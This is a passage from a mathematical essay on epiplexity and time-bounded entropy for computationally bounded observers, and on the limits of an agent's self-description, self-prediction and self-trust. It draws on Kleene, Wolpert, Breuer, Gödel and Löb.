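The set $\mathcal{V}$ must allow the observer to ignore $X$, so $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is Shannon's mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses a version for single cases, which is negative when a model would have predicted better without the input.

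Let $X$ be two fair coin flips, and let $Y$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. $X$ determines $Y$, so their mutual information is one bit. Suppose an observer's rules can each use only one flip. Either flip alone leaves $Y$ at even odds, so $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is zero. If a helper compares the flips and gives the observer the result, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ rises to one bit. Shannon's theory rules out such a gain, because processing $X$ cannot increase its mutual information with $Y$. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which becomes informative to a reader only after someone decrypts it.

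Finzi and colleagues criticize this measure because it limits the time a rule takes to run but not the time needed to find the rule. Their more important criticism is that it counts only what remains unpredictable. Two data sets can leave an observer with the same loss even if it had to learn thousands of regularities from the first and a single one from the second.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

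Their own proposal measures the learned part as well, using a two-part code. To send someone data, you can first send a program $P$ that gives every possible data set a probability, and then use those probabilities to encode the actual data. The program takes $|P|$ bits. An outcome with probability 1/8 takes three bits, and in general the data take $\log_2 1/P(X)$ bits. Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that run within $T(n)$ steps on data of $n$ bits. The best of them is

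$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\right\},$$

and its two costs are the two quantities in the paper's title:

$$S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)].$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"), the structure that the best program contains. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, what the program leaves as noise.

Suppose the data are 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. A program that treats the coin as fair might take 100 bits, and encoding the tosses would take another 10,000. A program that includes the 90 per cent figure might take 120 bits, but it would encode the tosses in about 4,690. If no other program gives a smaller total, the epiplexity is 120 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 4,690. With only ten tosses, the fair-coin program gives the smaller total, 110 bits compared with about 125.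 A regularity therefore belongs in the program only if including it saves more bits than it takes to state, and epiplexity usually grows with the amount of data.

Each program in $\mathcal{P}_T$ must be able both to produce random samples and to calculate the probability of any given string within the time limit. The second requirement excludes the pseudorandom generator itself. Run on a random seed, the generator samples its own outputs perfectly, but it can't calculate how probable a given string is without finding out which seeds produce it. For an output of $n$ bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that

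$$H_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) > n-2-n\varepsilon(k),\qquad S_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le c+n\varepsilon(k),$$

where $U_k$ is a random seed, "Poly" means any polynomial time limit, $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(k)$ is the tiny advantage that a feasible test may have.

The proof turns a good model into a test for randomness. Suppose a fast program $P$ could encode the generator's outputs in far fewer than $n$ bits. The test flags any string on which $P$ saves at least $t$ bits, and so any string to which $P$ gives a probability of at least $2^{-(n-t)}$. Probabilities sum to 1, so there are at most $2^{n-t}$ such strings, and the test flags a truly random string with probability at most $2^{-t}$. The probability that it flags the generator's output can be at most $\varepsilon(k)$ higher. Adding these bounds for every $t$ from 1 to $n$ gives an average saving of at most $1+n\varepsilon(k)$ bits.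 The fair-coin program already achieves a total of about $n$ bits, so a longer program can save almost nothing more.

### Computation can create information

Finzi and colleagues use these two quantities to explain three apparent paradoxes. Each is a claim that is true for an unbounded observer but not for a bounded one. One is that a deterministic process can't create information. In Shannon's theory, $H(f(X))\le H(X)$ for any function $f$, which assumes that the observer can work out the probability of an output by checking every input that leads to it. Similarly, the Kolmogorov complexity of $f(x)$ is at most that of $x$ plus about the length of $f$, but only because "run $f$ on $x$" counts as a description however long $f$ takes to run.

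For an observer with a time limit, a pseudorandom generator raises the entropy from about $k$ bits to about $n$. This breaks the old rule that a function can't add information, but a function still can't add much if a short, fast program reverses it.

Unlike a generator, which creates only noise, some processes also create structure. Finzi and colleagues showed this with elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are $2^8=256$ rules. The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict from a starting row of 64 cells what the row would be 48 steps later, and measured the information in 100 million cells of output.

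| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | falls quickly to its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | doesn't fall | high | low |
| 54 | falls slowly and keeps falling | medium | high |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite colour of its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the pattern has moved 48 places. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways, which a network can learn gradually. The three rules are equally short and take the same time to run.

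The same reasoning explains how a chess program such as AlphaZero can learn tens of millions of network parameters from rules that take a few hundred bytes. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies this reasoning to simulated market crises and notes that the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code. The code would help only a learner with enough time to run it.

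### The order of the data

For an unbounded observer, it makes no difference whether $X$ or $Y$ comes first, because $H(X)+H(Y\mid X)=H(Y)+H(X\mid Y)$. Suppose $Y=f(X)$, where $f$ is a one-way permutation, a reversible function that is fast to compute but infeasible to invert. The unbounded observer inverts it by trying every input, so both orders cost $n$ bits. For a polynomial-time observer, Finzi and colleagues prove that

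$$H_{\text{Poly}}(Y)+H_{\text{Poly}}(X\mid Y) > H_{\text{Poly}}(X)+H_{\text{Poly}}(Y\mid X)+c\log n$$

for every constant $c$ once $n$ is large enough. $X$ and $Y$ cost about $n$ bits each on their own, and $Y$ costs almost nothing once $X$ is known. If a fast model could predict $X$ from $Y$ cheaply, it would give the correct $X$ a fairly high probability, and drawing samples from the model would then invert $f$.

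One experiment used eight steps of rule 30, a cellular automaton that researchers believe to be one-way, meaning that it is easy to run forwards but hard to invert. A transformer reached the lowest possible loss when predicting forwards, but never when predicting backwards.

The order of data can affect its structure as well as its noise. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of 1 to 160 million parameters on about five billion characters of chess games from the website Lichess. In one version, each game's moves came before the final position, which anyone can work out by playing them through. In the other, the position came first and the network had to predict the moves that led to it. The position-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, although the difference disappeared when the networks had little computing time.

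### Models larger than the process they predict

A model that maximises the likelihood of its data may need to be more complicated than the process that produced them, even though it can do no better than match that process. The process only has to generate data, while the model must also calculate probabilities, and it may have too little time to do this by brute force. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever about detective stories. The author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a model that predicts the name must work it out from the clues.

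One experiment ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. Each hidden cell doubled the number of possible starting rows. The network eventually reached the lowest possible loss, but the computing time it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the epiplexity rose too. Another experiment used sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol determined the probabilities of the next. Epiplexity was highest when the network saw some of these probabilities and had to estimate the rest from the sequence. It then needed one method for using the given probabilities and another for estimating the missing ones, although the program that generated the data did no estimation.

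A bounded observer may also need extra concepts because it doesn't have time to run a simple law. In the Game of Life, an observer without time to apply the law step by step can still learn to recognise common moving shapes and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues call a system emergent if two observers with different time limits find equal structure in a single step, but over many steps the one with less time finds more, by a margin that increases as the system grows. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

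Finzi and colleagues did find a similar effect with 64 steps of rule 54. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. With limited computing time, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as computing time increased. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step networks did better, and both the total code length and the epiplexity fell abruptly. More computing time can therefore reduce the structure an observer finds, though they expect this to be unusual with natural data.

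### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search all programs for $P^*$, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks instead. Storing a network's weights directly would greatly overstate what it has learned, so they estimate the information it absorbs during training. For $M$ training examples, let $a_i$ be the network's log loss on the $i$th example just before it trains on it, and $b_i$ the finished network's log loss on the same example. The simpler of their two estimates is

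$$|P|\approx(a_1-b_1)+(a_2-b_2)+\cdots+(a_M-b_M),$$

which is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 8 bits to 3 over the first million characters and then stays level, the area is 2.5 million bits. With pure noise the loss never falls, and with a trivial pattern it falls at once, so the area is small in both cases.

This estimate isn't a rigorous bound. Finzi and colleagues also describe a method that produces an actual code for the network, which *Requential Coding* (2026) develops in full. A student network generates batches of possible training data, and a stronger teacher network selects the ones to train on. The code records only the teacher's choices, since anyone who has them can repeat the training and obtain the same student. Finzi and colleagues found this method two to ten times slower than the simpler estimate. The simpler estimates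 were typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked similar data sets in the same order.

With the slower method and a limit of $6\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small greyscale images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. For larger data sets, the paper used published formulas for how loss falls with more data. With unlimited computing time, its figures for text imply that a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) contain about $9\times10^{10}$ bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes, which is about 3 per cent of the total information.

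All these estimates depend on the type of network. If a network learned half as fast in the example above, the area would double to 5 million bits for the same data. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the network size and training settings that give the shortest total code, and they argue that the remaining errors are unlikely to reverse a large difference between data sets. But they still choose among transformers trained in a particular way. If the loss never falls, these networks found no pattern, but another program with the same time limit might find one.

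### Transfer to new tasks

Finzi and colleagues suggest that a model with more structure has more to reuse on unfamiliar tasks. To test this, they trained chess networks of 10 million parameters on 50,000 further examples of each of two new tasks. The network that had learned from positions first was equally good at difficult puzzles and significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

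This result has another possible explanation. In the judging task, the network reads a position and then judges it, and the position-first network had already been trained on inputs that start with a position. The other network had only been trained to produce positions at the end of a game. The position-first network had no advantage on the puzzles, which began with a sequence of moves. A fairer test would compare two data sets that differ in epiplexity but resemble the new task equally closely.

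Evidence from language models is also mixed. Finzi and colleagues re-examined an existing method that favours whichever type of text is currently reducing the loss fastest. It had improved results on unfamiliar text and tasks, and they found that it also raised estimated epiplexity when selecting from a text collection called the Pile. But *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports that training on just the largest part of the Pile beats the best selection methods, so results on that collection are weak evidence of what makes a selection good. The same paper tests epiplexity more directly, using a method that chooses text for its predicted contribution to epiplexity. With a budget of 15 billion tokens, this method gave the best results on a set of ten language tasks.

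*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) challenges the claim that estimates of epiplexity explain how well a model does on new tasks. Its counterexample keeps the training and testing procedure fixed. The paper adds that the practical estimates don't closely match the formal definition, and that linking them to a particular task requires further argument. This counts against using epiplexity to predict success in general, but not against the definition. Finzi and colleagues themselves warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on any given task, since what a model has learned may be irrelevant to that task.

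### Unproved assumptions and unlimited search

The theorems about generators and order assume that one-way functions exist. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. If none existed, the theorems would have nothing to apply to, although the definitions and measurements would remain. The theorems also separate only polynomial time from anything slower. Finzi and colleagues suggest that smaller differences, such as between quadratic and cubic time, may matter more for real networks.

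More seriously, the definition limits how long $P^*$ may run but not how long finding it may take. Suppose the data are always the same million-bit string, produced by a pseudorandom generator from one secret 256-bit seed. A short, fast program containing the generator and the seed predicts the string perfectly, so the time-bounded entropy is zero, even though no feasible observer could discover that program from the string. The earlier theorem avoids this case only because its seed is drawn at random each time, so no program can contain it in advance.

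Finzi and colleagues criticize Xu and colleagues' measure for ignoring the time needed to find a rule, but their own formal definition ignores it too. Their practical estimates do better, because the program they measure has to repeat the network's training within the time limit.

The problem also affects the proof that data with high epiplexity exist. The proof pairs random inputs with the outputs of a function that depends on a secret key. For almost every key, the best program is longer than a bound that grows with the logarithm of the size of the data, which is roughly 40 bits for a trillion bits. But under the proof's cryptographic assumption, no observer can learn such a program from examples in polynomial time, because it could then also tell the function from a random one.

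## Self-description and self-prediction

The robot on the eight-cell track has too little memory to store its own program. According to a common argument, no agent of any size can contain a complete model of itself. The model would be part of the agent, so it would have to include a model of the model, then a model of that, without end.

An agent's model of itself does not need a separate part for each part of the agent. A program can describe itself without one, because it can use one piece of text in two ways. Some maps do need a separate part for each thing they show, and such a map cannot fully include itself. Suppose an artist paints a map of a town on the ground in the town square, to scale and with everything in the town on it. The map has to show the square with the map in it, so it needs a smaller map, which needs a smaller one still. At some point the brush is too thick to paint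 the next one, and the map remains incomplete.

### A program that has its own source code

*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) includes a Python program that prints its own source code without opening the file that contains it. Here is a program of this kind:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template. In it, `%r` marks a gap for a piece of quoted text, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single per cent sign. The second line puts the template into its own gap and prints the result, which is exactly the program above. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. This one is 41 characters long, counting line breaks, and its template is 20. The template can describe a program twice its length because the program uses it twice, as the frame and as the text that fills the gap.

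*Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) divides a quine into two halves, Alice and Bob. Alice contains Bob's text as a quotation and prints it. Alice is only an instruction to print Bob's text, so Bob can reconstruct Alice from that text without containing a quotation of Alice. Neither half has to contain a copy of itself, so there is no infinite regress.

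The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general theorem behind this in 1938. Number all programs, and let $\varphi_e$ be the function that program $e$ computes. In its usual modern form, Kleene's second recursion theorem concerns any computable function $f$ that turns every program number into another program number. For every such $f$ there is a program $e$ with

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}.$$

We can think of $f$ as a mechanical way of altering programs. Whatever the alteration, some program behaves the same before and after it. For example, if $f(n) = n+1$, no number equals $f$ of itself, but some program still does exactly what the next program in the list does.

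The survey's proof is short. For any $x$, let $q(x)$ be the number of a program that runs program $x$ on the number $x$ and, if that produces $v$, runs program $v$ on its own input. Since $f$ and $q$ are computable, some program $b$ computes $f(q(x))$ for every $x$. Let $e = q(b)$. Program $e$ runs $b$ on $b$, gets $f(q(b))$, which is $f(e)$, and then does whatever program $f(e)$ does.

*Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) derives self-description from the theorem. Let $f(y)$ be the number of a program that ignores its input and prints $y$. The theorem gives a number $e$ such that the program numbered $e$ behaves like the program numbered $f(e)$, so it prints $e$, its own number.

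A program can also use its source code for other purposes. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) describes a function $g(e, y)$ as a "blueprint" for what a program should do with its own code $e$ and an input $y$. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program follows it. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) uses the theorem to obtain a program that prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine from the same theorem. The machine uses one description twice, first as instructions for building a new machine and then as text to copy into it.

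The theorem assumes unlimited memory, but a bounded agent needs enough room for the quoted copy. If the rest of a program takes 10,000 bits, the quoted copy takes about 10,000 more, and a short routine to assemble the two adds a little. The robot has far too little memory for this, but a larger agent with a short program may have enough.

The theorem also does not show how an agent could discover its source code if its designer had not built it in. Svozil points out that no general procedure can infer a program from its behaviour. Two programs may behave identically for a million steps and then differ.

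### What the source code leaves out

Source code describes how an agent changes from one state to another, but not which state the agent is in now. The robot's program is the same in state $a$ as in state $d$. An agent without inputs could work out its current state from its code, its starting state and the time. An agent with inputs would also need a record of everything it had observed.

An agent's memory can't always hold a complete record of its own current state. Suppose an agent has eight bits of memory and sets aside four of them for a record of all eight. The record can take only 16 forms, while the memory has 256 possible states, so the record can be complete and correct for at most 16 of them. The agent could instead use the four bits for an exact copy of the other four. This copy would leave out the four bits that store it, and it would be out of date as soon as the copied bits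 changed.

Svozil adds that an agent may change its state by inspecting it. He models this with a function that turns every possible measurement result into a different one, and uses a diagonal argument to show that some conceivable self-measurement is unavailable. The proof is valid, but it assumes that inspection always changes the result. He accepts that the disturbance could be arbitrarily small in classical physics but has a minimum size in quantum physics. Even an unavoidable disturbance may do no harm if the agent knows how it changes the state. For example, if each reading of a counter adds one to it, a reader who sees 7 knows that it now stands at 8.

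Having a program's source code doesn't tell an agent what the program will do, because the diagonal argument still applies. For any program $P$ that reads other programs and predicts whether they will print 0 or 1, Kleene's theorem provides a program $D$ that obtains its own text, runs $P$ on it and prints the opposite of $P$'s prediction. Self-description therefore makes this failure of prediction possible. Svozil similarly concludes that a deterministic machine can contain a complete description of itself and still be unpredictable in some respects.

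The regress argument holds for simulations, though it fails for descriptions. Suppose a program starts by simulating its whole run, step by step, to predict its action. The simulated program also starts by simulating itself, and so on, so the program never acts. If the run ended after $T$ steps, the simulation would take at least $T$ steps and the program would still have to act on the result, so $T$ would have to be at least $T+1$, which is impossible.

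A program can avoid the regress if it has a shortcut. If its last instruction is "print 7", and nothing earlier can prevent it from reaching that instruction, it can predict that it will print 7 without simulating anything. An agent may similarly be able to tell from its code that it always stops at red lights. (Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.)

### Popper, MacKay and predictions that come true

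In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even a machine that obeys classical physics could not predict its own future completely. He named one of his arguments after Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who lives faster than he can write his life story. If a machine tries to record everything it does, each entry is another event to record, so the machine falls further behind. Another argument concerns what Popper called the Oedipus effect, the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. If we give a machine a description of its current state, taking in the description changes the machine, so the description is then out of date.

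Donald MacKay, a physicist who worked on the brain, argued in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) that even if your brain is deterministic, there is no complete description of it that you would be mistaken to reject. Suppose a scientist uses a complete description of your brain to predict what you will choose. If you came to believe the description, your brain would change and the description would no longer be accurate. The scientist could look instead for a description that would be accurate if you believed it. But its accuracy would then depend on your believing it, so you would not be mistaken to reject it.

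Some predictions remain true after their subjects hear them. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed this for elections, and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a similar result for social predictions. Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote without a published forecast, and a forecast adds 0.2 points to her share for each point it is above 50. A forecast of 52 per cent would be wrong because it would raise her share to 52.4, but a forecast of 52.5 would raise it to exactly 52.5.

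As long as the result varies continuously with the forecast, at least one accurate forecast exists. The result can't be below a forecast of 0 per cent or above a forecast of 100 per cent, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range.

A prediction of yes or no has no value in between, so whether it can come true depends on how the person it describes responds to it. For example, a person can respond in four ways to a prediction about whether they will go to a party.

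| Response to the prediction | Hears "you will go" | Hears "you will stay" | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| always goes | goes | goes | "you will go" |
| always stays | stays | stays | "you will stay" |
| complies | goes | stays | both |
| defies | stays | goes | neither |

Only the defiant person makes every announced prediction false, and even she can't do so if the prediction may give probabilities and she chooses at random. The Oedipus effect therefore rules out self-prediction only when the agent reacts against its own forecasts, as the program $D$ does. The forecaster also has to know how the subject will respond, which may be the harder problem in practice. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists a result of this kind from economics, that no computer can forecast an economy perfectly if the people in it know the forecasting program.

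The Tristram Shandy argument is stronger, since it doesn't depend on how the machine responds to a prediction. But it applies only to a machine that has to list its activities one by one. A clock that prints "I will print this sentence every hour" can correctly predict all its future printing in one line.

MacKay's conclusion extends to a choice only if believing the prediction could change the choice. A complete description of a person's brain must include her beliefs, so its accuracy depends on whether she believes it. Whether she goes to the party is a much coarser fact, which may not depend on that belief at all. When she does whatever she believes is predicted, either prediction would be true if she believed it, but, as MacKay said, she has no unconditional obligation to believe either. If she always goes, "you will go" is true whether or not she believes it, and she would be wrong to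 reject it.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, is harsher on Popper and MacKay, calling their work quite informal and some statements in a later version of Popper's argument formally meaningless. He also says that adaptive control theory and Bellman's equations refute MacKay's claim that a prediction can't allow for the effect of learning it. Bellman's equations describe a plan in which an agent makes each choice the best one given the choices that will follow. This shows that a forecast can allow for its own effects, but it doesn't answer MacKay's point that such a forecast may be accurate only if the agent believes it.

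### Breuer's theorem

Thomas Breuer proved in 1995 that an observer inside a system can't distinguish all the states of that system. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives a short statement of the theorem. Let $w$ be a state of the whole system and $R(w)$ the corresponding state of the observer. If $R(w) = R(w')$ for two different states $w$ and $w'$, the observer can't tell which one the system is in. At least one such pair exists unless the rest of the system is trivial. In the classical case, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

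For the robot, $R$ keeps the memory state and drops the cell. Each memory state occurs in eight of the 32 joint states, and those eight form 28 pairs the robot can't distinguish. In total, it can't distinguish 112 of the 496 possible pairs.

More memory would not solve the problem, because the robot's memory is part of the system. With five bits, the robot would have 32 memory states, but the whole system would have $8 \times 32 = 256$ joint states, still eight for each memory state.

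The theorem holds for any laws of motion and any amount of computing power, and for a finite classical system it can be proved by counting. But it assumes that all the joint states with the same memory can occur. A robot that started in the left half, and is justified in assuming so, can identify the state of the whole system, including itself, once it reaches cell 5.

The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent is ignorant of itself. The robot's four memory states lead to different behaviour where they need to, and the differences it misses are between cells. To get a limit on self-knowledge, we have to treat one part of the agent as the observer and the whole agent as the system. Suppose the robot codes its memory states $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the left bit serves as a monitor. The monitor then distinguishes $a$ and $b$ from $c$ and $d$, but not $a$ from $b$.

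*Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* accepts that the theorem covers both quantum and classical measurement, but disputes Breuer's further conclusion that an observer inside a quantum system can't tell a pure state from a statistical mixture. It argues that the observer can examine individual events in its records as well as their overall statistics. This dispute concerns the interpretation of quantum measurement and doesn't affect the counting argument.

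### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert's main impossibility result requires even weaker assumptions than Breuer's. Let $U$ be the set of possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions $(X, Y)$ on $U$. The setup $X(u)$ is how the device is configured in history $u$, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion $Y(u)$ is its answer, $+1$ for yes or $-1$ for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history.

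The device weakly infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$ that $\Gamma$ can take, there is a possible setup $x$ such that in every history with $X(u)=x$,

$$Y(u) = +1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \Gamma(u)=\gamma.$$

Suppose a computer has to predict whether tomorrow will be dry, rainy or snowy. To infer the weather in this sense, it needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be dry?", another for "Will it rain?" and a third for "Will it snow?"

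Every device fails to infer some quantity. The proof uses the opposite of the device's own conclusion, $\Gamma(u)=-Y(u)$, and the question is whether $\Gamma(u)=+1$. The device answers yes when $Y(u)=+1$ and no when $Y(u)=-1$, but the correct answers are the reverse, so it is wrong in every history, whatever its setup.

Suppose the computer answers yes by switching on a lamp and no by leaving it off. It can't correctly answer the question "Will the lamp be off?", because answering yes turns the lamp on and answering no leaves it off. Wolpert also gives a version that looks like an ordinary question about the future. In a deterministic universe, every state in which the lamp is on now leads to some state tomorrow. The computer has to say whether tomorrow's state will lie outside that set of later states, and it can't get this right because the question is equivalent to the one about the lamp.

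The proof doesn't depend on how the device gets from its setup to its conclusion, so computing power makes no difference. The conclusion would still be wrong if the device were infinitely fast, could solve problems that no computer can solve, or even had the correct answer in its program. The definition doesn't involve time, so the result covers observation and memory as well as prediction. Wolpert concludes that, even in a classical universe without chaos, Laplace was in a limited sense wrong to think that someone with complete knowledge of the present could predict the future without error.

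A device also can't infer its own conclusion. The difficulty is narrow, since any answer to "Will you answer yes?" is correct and any answer to "Will you answer no?" is wrong. It arises because the same signal is both the answer and the subject of the question. If the computer has a separate screen, the screen can correctly report whether the lamp is off. The computer can then answer the original question, although the screen can't answer the same question about itself.

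Wolpert also shows that for any single quantity, some device infers it, so the theorem doesn't identify any fact that nobody can know. A bystander, for example, can infer the quantity that our computer cannot, by looking at the lamp to see whether it is off.

Wolpert also proves that two devices can't infer each other if they are distinguishable, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If the first infers the second, it has a setup that guarantees $Y_1 = Y_2$. If the second infers the first, it has a setup that guarantees $Y_2 = -Y_1$, since it must be able to answer whether the first device will answer no. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur in the same history, where the two conclusions would have to be both equal and opposite. Unlike the question about the lamp, this limit doesn't require a specially constructed case, since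 two forecasters trying to predict each other is a fairly ordinary situation.

The limit becomes much weaker once we allow mistakes. Suppose each device has two setups, chosen independently and with equal probability. On a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy and 0 is no better than guessing, Wolpert's formula caps the product of the two accuracies at 1/4. Both devices can therefore have an accuracy of 1/2, which means each can be right about the other 75% of the time.

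Weak inference is a worst-case standard. The device must be able to guarantee a correct answer to every question about a quantity, even if what Wolpert calls a malicious demon picks the question. Wolpert notes that the limits are often irrelevant, because we usually care about particular quantities, not all of them. A computer could predict every eclipse for a thousand years and still fail the question about its lamp. We can't infer from the theorem how many practical questions an agent will get wrong, or how often it will mispredict its own decisions.

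### Monitoring every internal process

Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. They define being aware of a process as observing it and having a predictive model of it. They reason that an agent's monitoring of its internal processes is itself an internal process, so it needs monitoring too.

The argument assumes that an agent has limited computing resources and that every process uses at least some minimum amount of them, so the agent can run only finitely many processes. It also assumes that information takes time to travel, that awareness can lag behind a process only by a limited time, and that a diagram can show which process is aware of which, with an arrow from each process to any process it is aware of. If some process has no arrow pointing to it, the agent is unaware of that process, so the claim that an agent is never aware of all its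 own processes holds in this case.

Otherwise every process has an arrow pointing to it, and because there are finitely many processes, some of the arrows must form a loop. For example, process A might monitor B while B monitors A. Brcic and Yampolskiy then treat a whole connected group of processes as one larger process. They argue that no process can be aware of itself, because it would also have to be aware of its awareness, and aware of that, and so on without end, which would take unlimited resources. The agent is therefore unaware of the larger process.

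They call this a proof sketch and leave open whether such loops can exist. The claim that a process can't be aware of itself is the weak point. By their own account, a model is simpler than the process it represents, so it must leave something out. A process could therefore have a simplified model of itself without modelling every layer of its own awareness. Kleene's theorem also shows that even a complete description of a program doesn't need infinitely many layers.

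The argument about resources is better when we count the steps that monitoring takes. If monitoring one step of computation takes another full step, complete monitoring leaves no steps for anything else. But one monitoring step can summarise several others. If it covers ten, an agent that does 900 steps of useful work needs 90 steps to monitor that work, nine to monitor those 90, and one to monitor the nine. Only one step in 1,000 then goes unmonitored, and the agent can check it in the next round.

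An agent that monitors itself through summaries loses detail. Limited resources therefore prevent an agent from monitoring everything in full detail while it also does other work. But Brcic and Yampolskiy haven't shown that an agent must leave some process out of even its rough summaries.

### Coarse-graining without a paradox

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) claims that the limits on an agent's model of itself come from coarse-graining, not from logical paradoxes. In his framework, a physical system stores information in stable states, each of which covers many microscopic arrangements. A self-model is made of these states, so it leaves out most of the microscopic differences inside the agent.

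One of his examples of a stable state is the output of a logic gate, where any voltage in a low range counts as 0 and any voltage in a high range counts as 1. Suppose an agent has a million such bits and wants to record the voltage of each one to about one part in a thousand. This takes ten bits per voltage, or ten million bits in total. Those bits have voltages too, and recording them would take a hundred million more. The regress from the start of this section does occur here, because each bit of the record has more physical detail than it can store, and a quine can't avoid it by using the same text twice.

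Like Breuer's argument, this one rests on counting. It doesn't depend on the preprint's extension of the framework to gravity, which Fagan presents as a hypothesis. The argument is sound, but it limits only what an agent can record about its physical details. An agent can still have an exact description of its program, since the program is the same whatever the precise voltages are.

Coarse-graining can also limit self-prediction. Fagan assumes that the microscopic world is deterministic, and that an agent's behaviour looks random only because a description of the agent leaves out details of its environment. Details missing from a self-model could likewise make an agent's own behaviour look random to it. How much they matter depends on how closely the self-model meets the condition that the robot's left-right sensor failed. Under that condition, all states in a block have the same probability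 of leading to any given other block. Engineers design digital circuits to meet it almost perfectly, so that any voltage in the low range has the same effect on the next gate. A digital agent can therefore ignore its voltages and still predict its next logical state from its current one and its input. There is no similar reason to expect a person's coarse description of her own brain to meet the condition.

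## Self-trust: what a reasoner can believe about its own reliability

An agent that can read its own program may also ask whether its conclusions are true. Suppose it reaches them by proof in a formal system $T$, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers). Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so claims about $T$'s proofs can be written in $T$ itself. Let $\vdash\varphi$ mean that $T$ proves $\varphi$, let $\Box\varphi$ be the sentence inside $T$ with that meaning, and let $\bot$ be a contradiction such as $0=1$.

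### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency:

$$\text{if } \nvdash \bot, \text{ then } \nvdash \neg\Box\bot.$$

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent system $T$ cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. The theorem gives no reason to doubt $T$. A stronger system can prove that $T$ is consistent. A proof inside $T$ would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

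Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box\varphi\to\varphi, \text{ then } \vdash\varphi.$$

In words, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can prove $\varphi$ itself. Gödel's theorem is the case where $\varphi$ is $\bot$, since $\Box\bot\to\bot$ is another way to write $\neg\Box\bot$. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, as an example. If $T$ could prove even the modest claim "if $T$ proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis is false.

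The proof uses three facts about provability. If $T$ proves $A$, it also proves $\Box A$. $T$ proves $\Box(A\to B)\to(\Box A\to\Box B)$, because joining proofs of $A\to B$ and $A$ gives a proof of $B$. And $T$ proves $\Box A\to\Box\Box A$. The proof also needs a sentence $\psi$ that is provably equivalent to $\Box\psi\to\varphi$, or "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$". The diagonal lemma, the counterpart for sentences of Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that $\psi$ exists. Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$.

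| Step | $T$ proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\Box\psi\to\Box(\Box\psi\to\varphi)$ | definition of $\psi$, with the first two facts |
| 2 | $\Box\psi\to(\Box\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi)$ | second fact |
| 3 | $\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi$ | third fact |
| 4 | $\Box\psi\to\varphi$ | the assumption |
| 5 | $\psi$ | step 4 is equivalent to $\psi$ |
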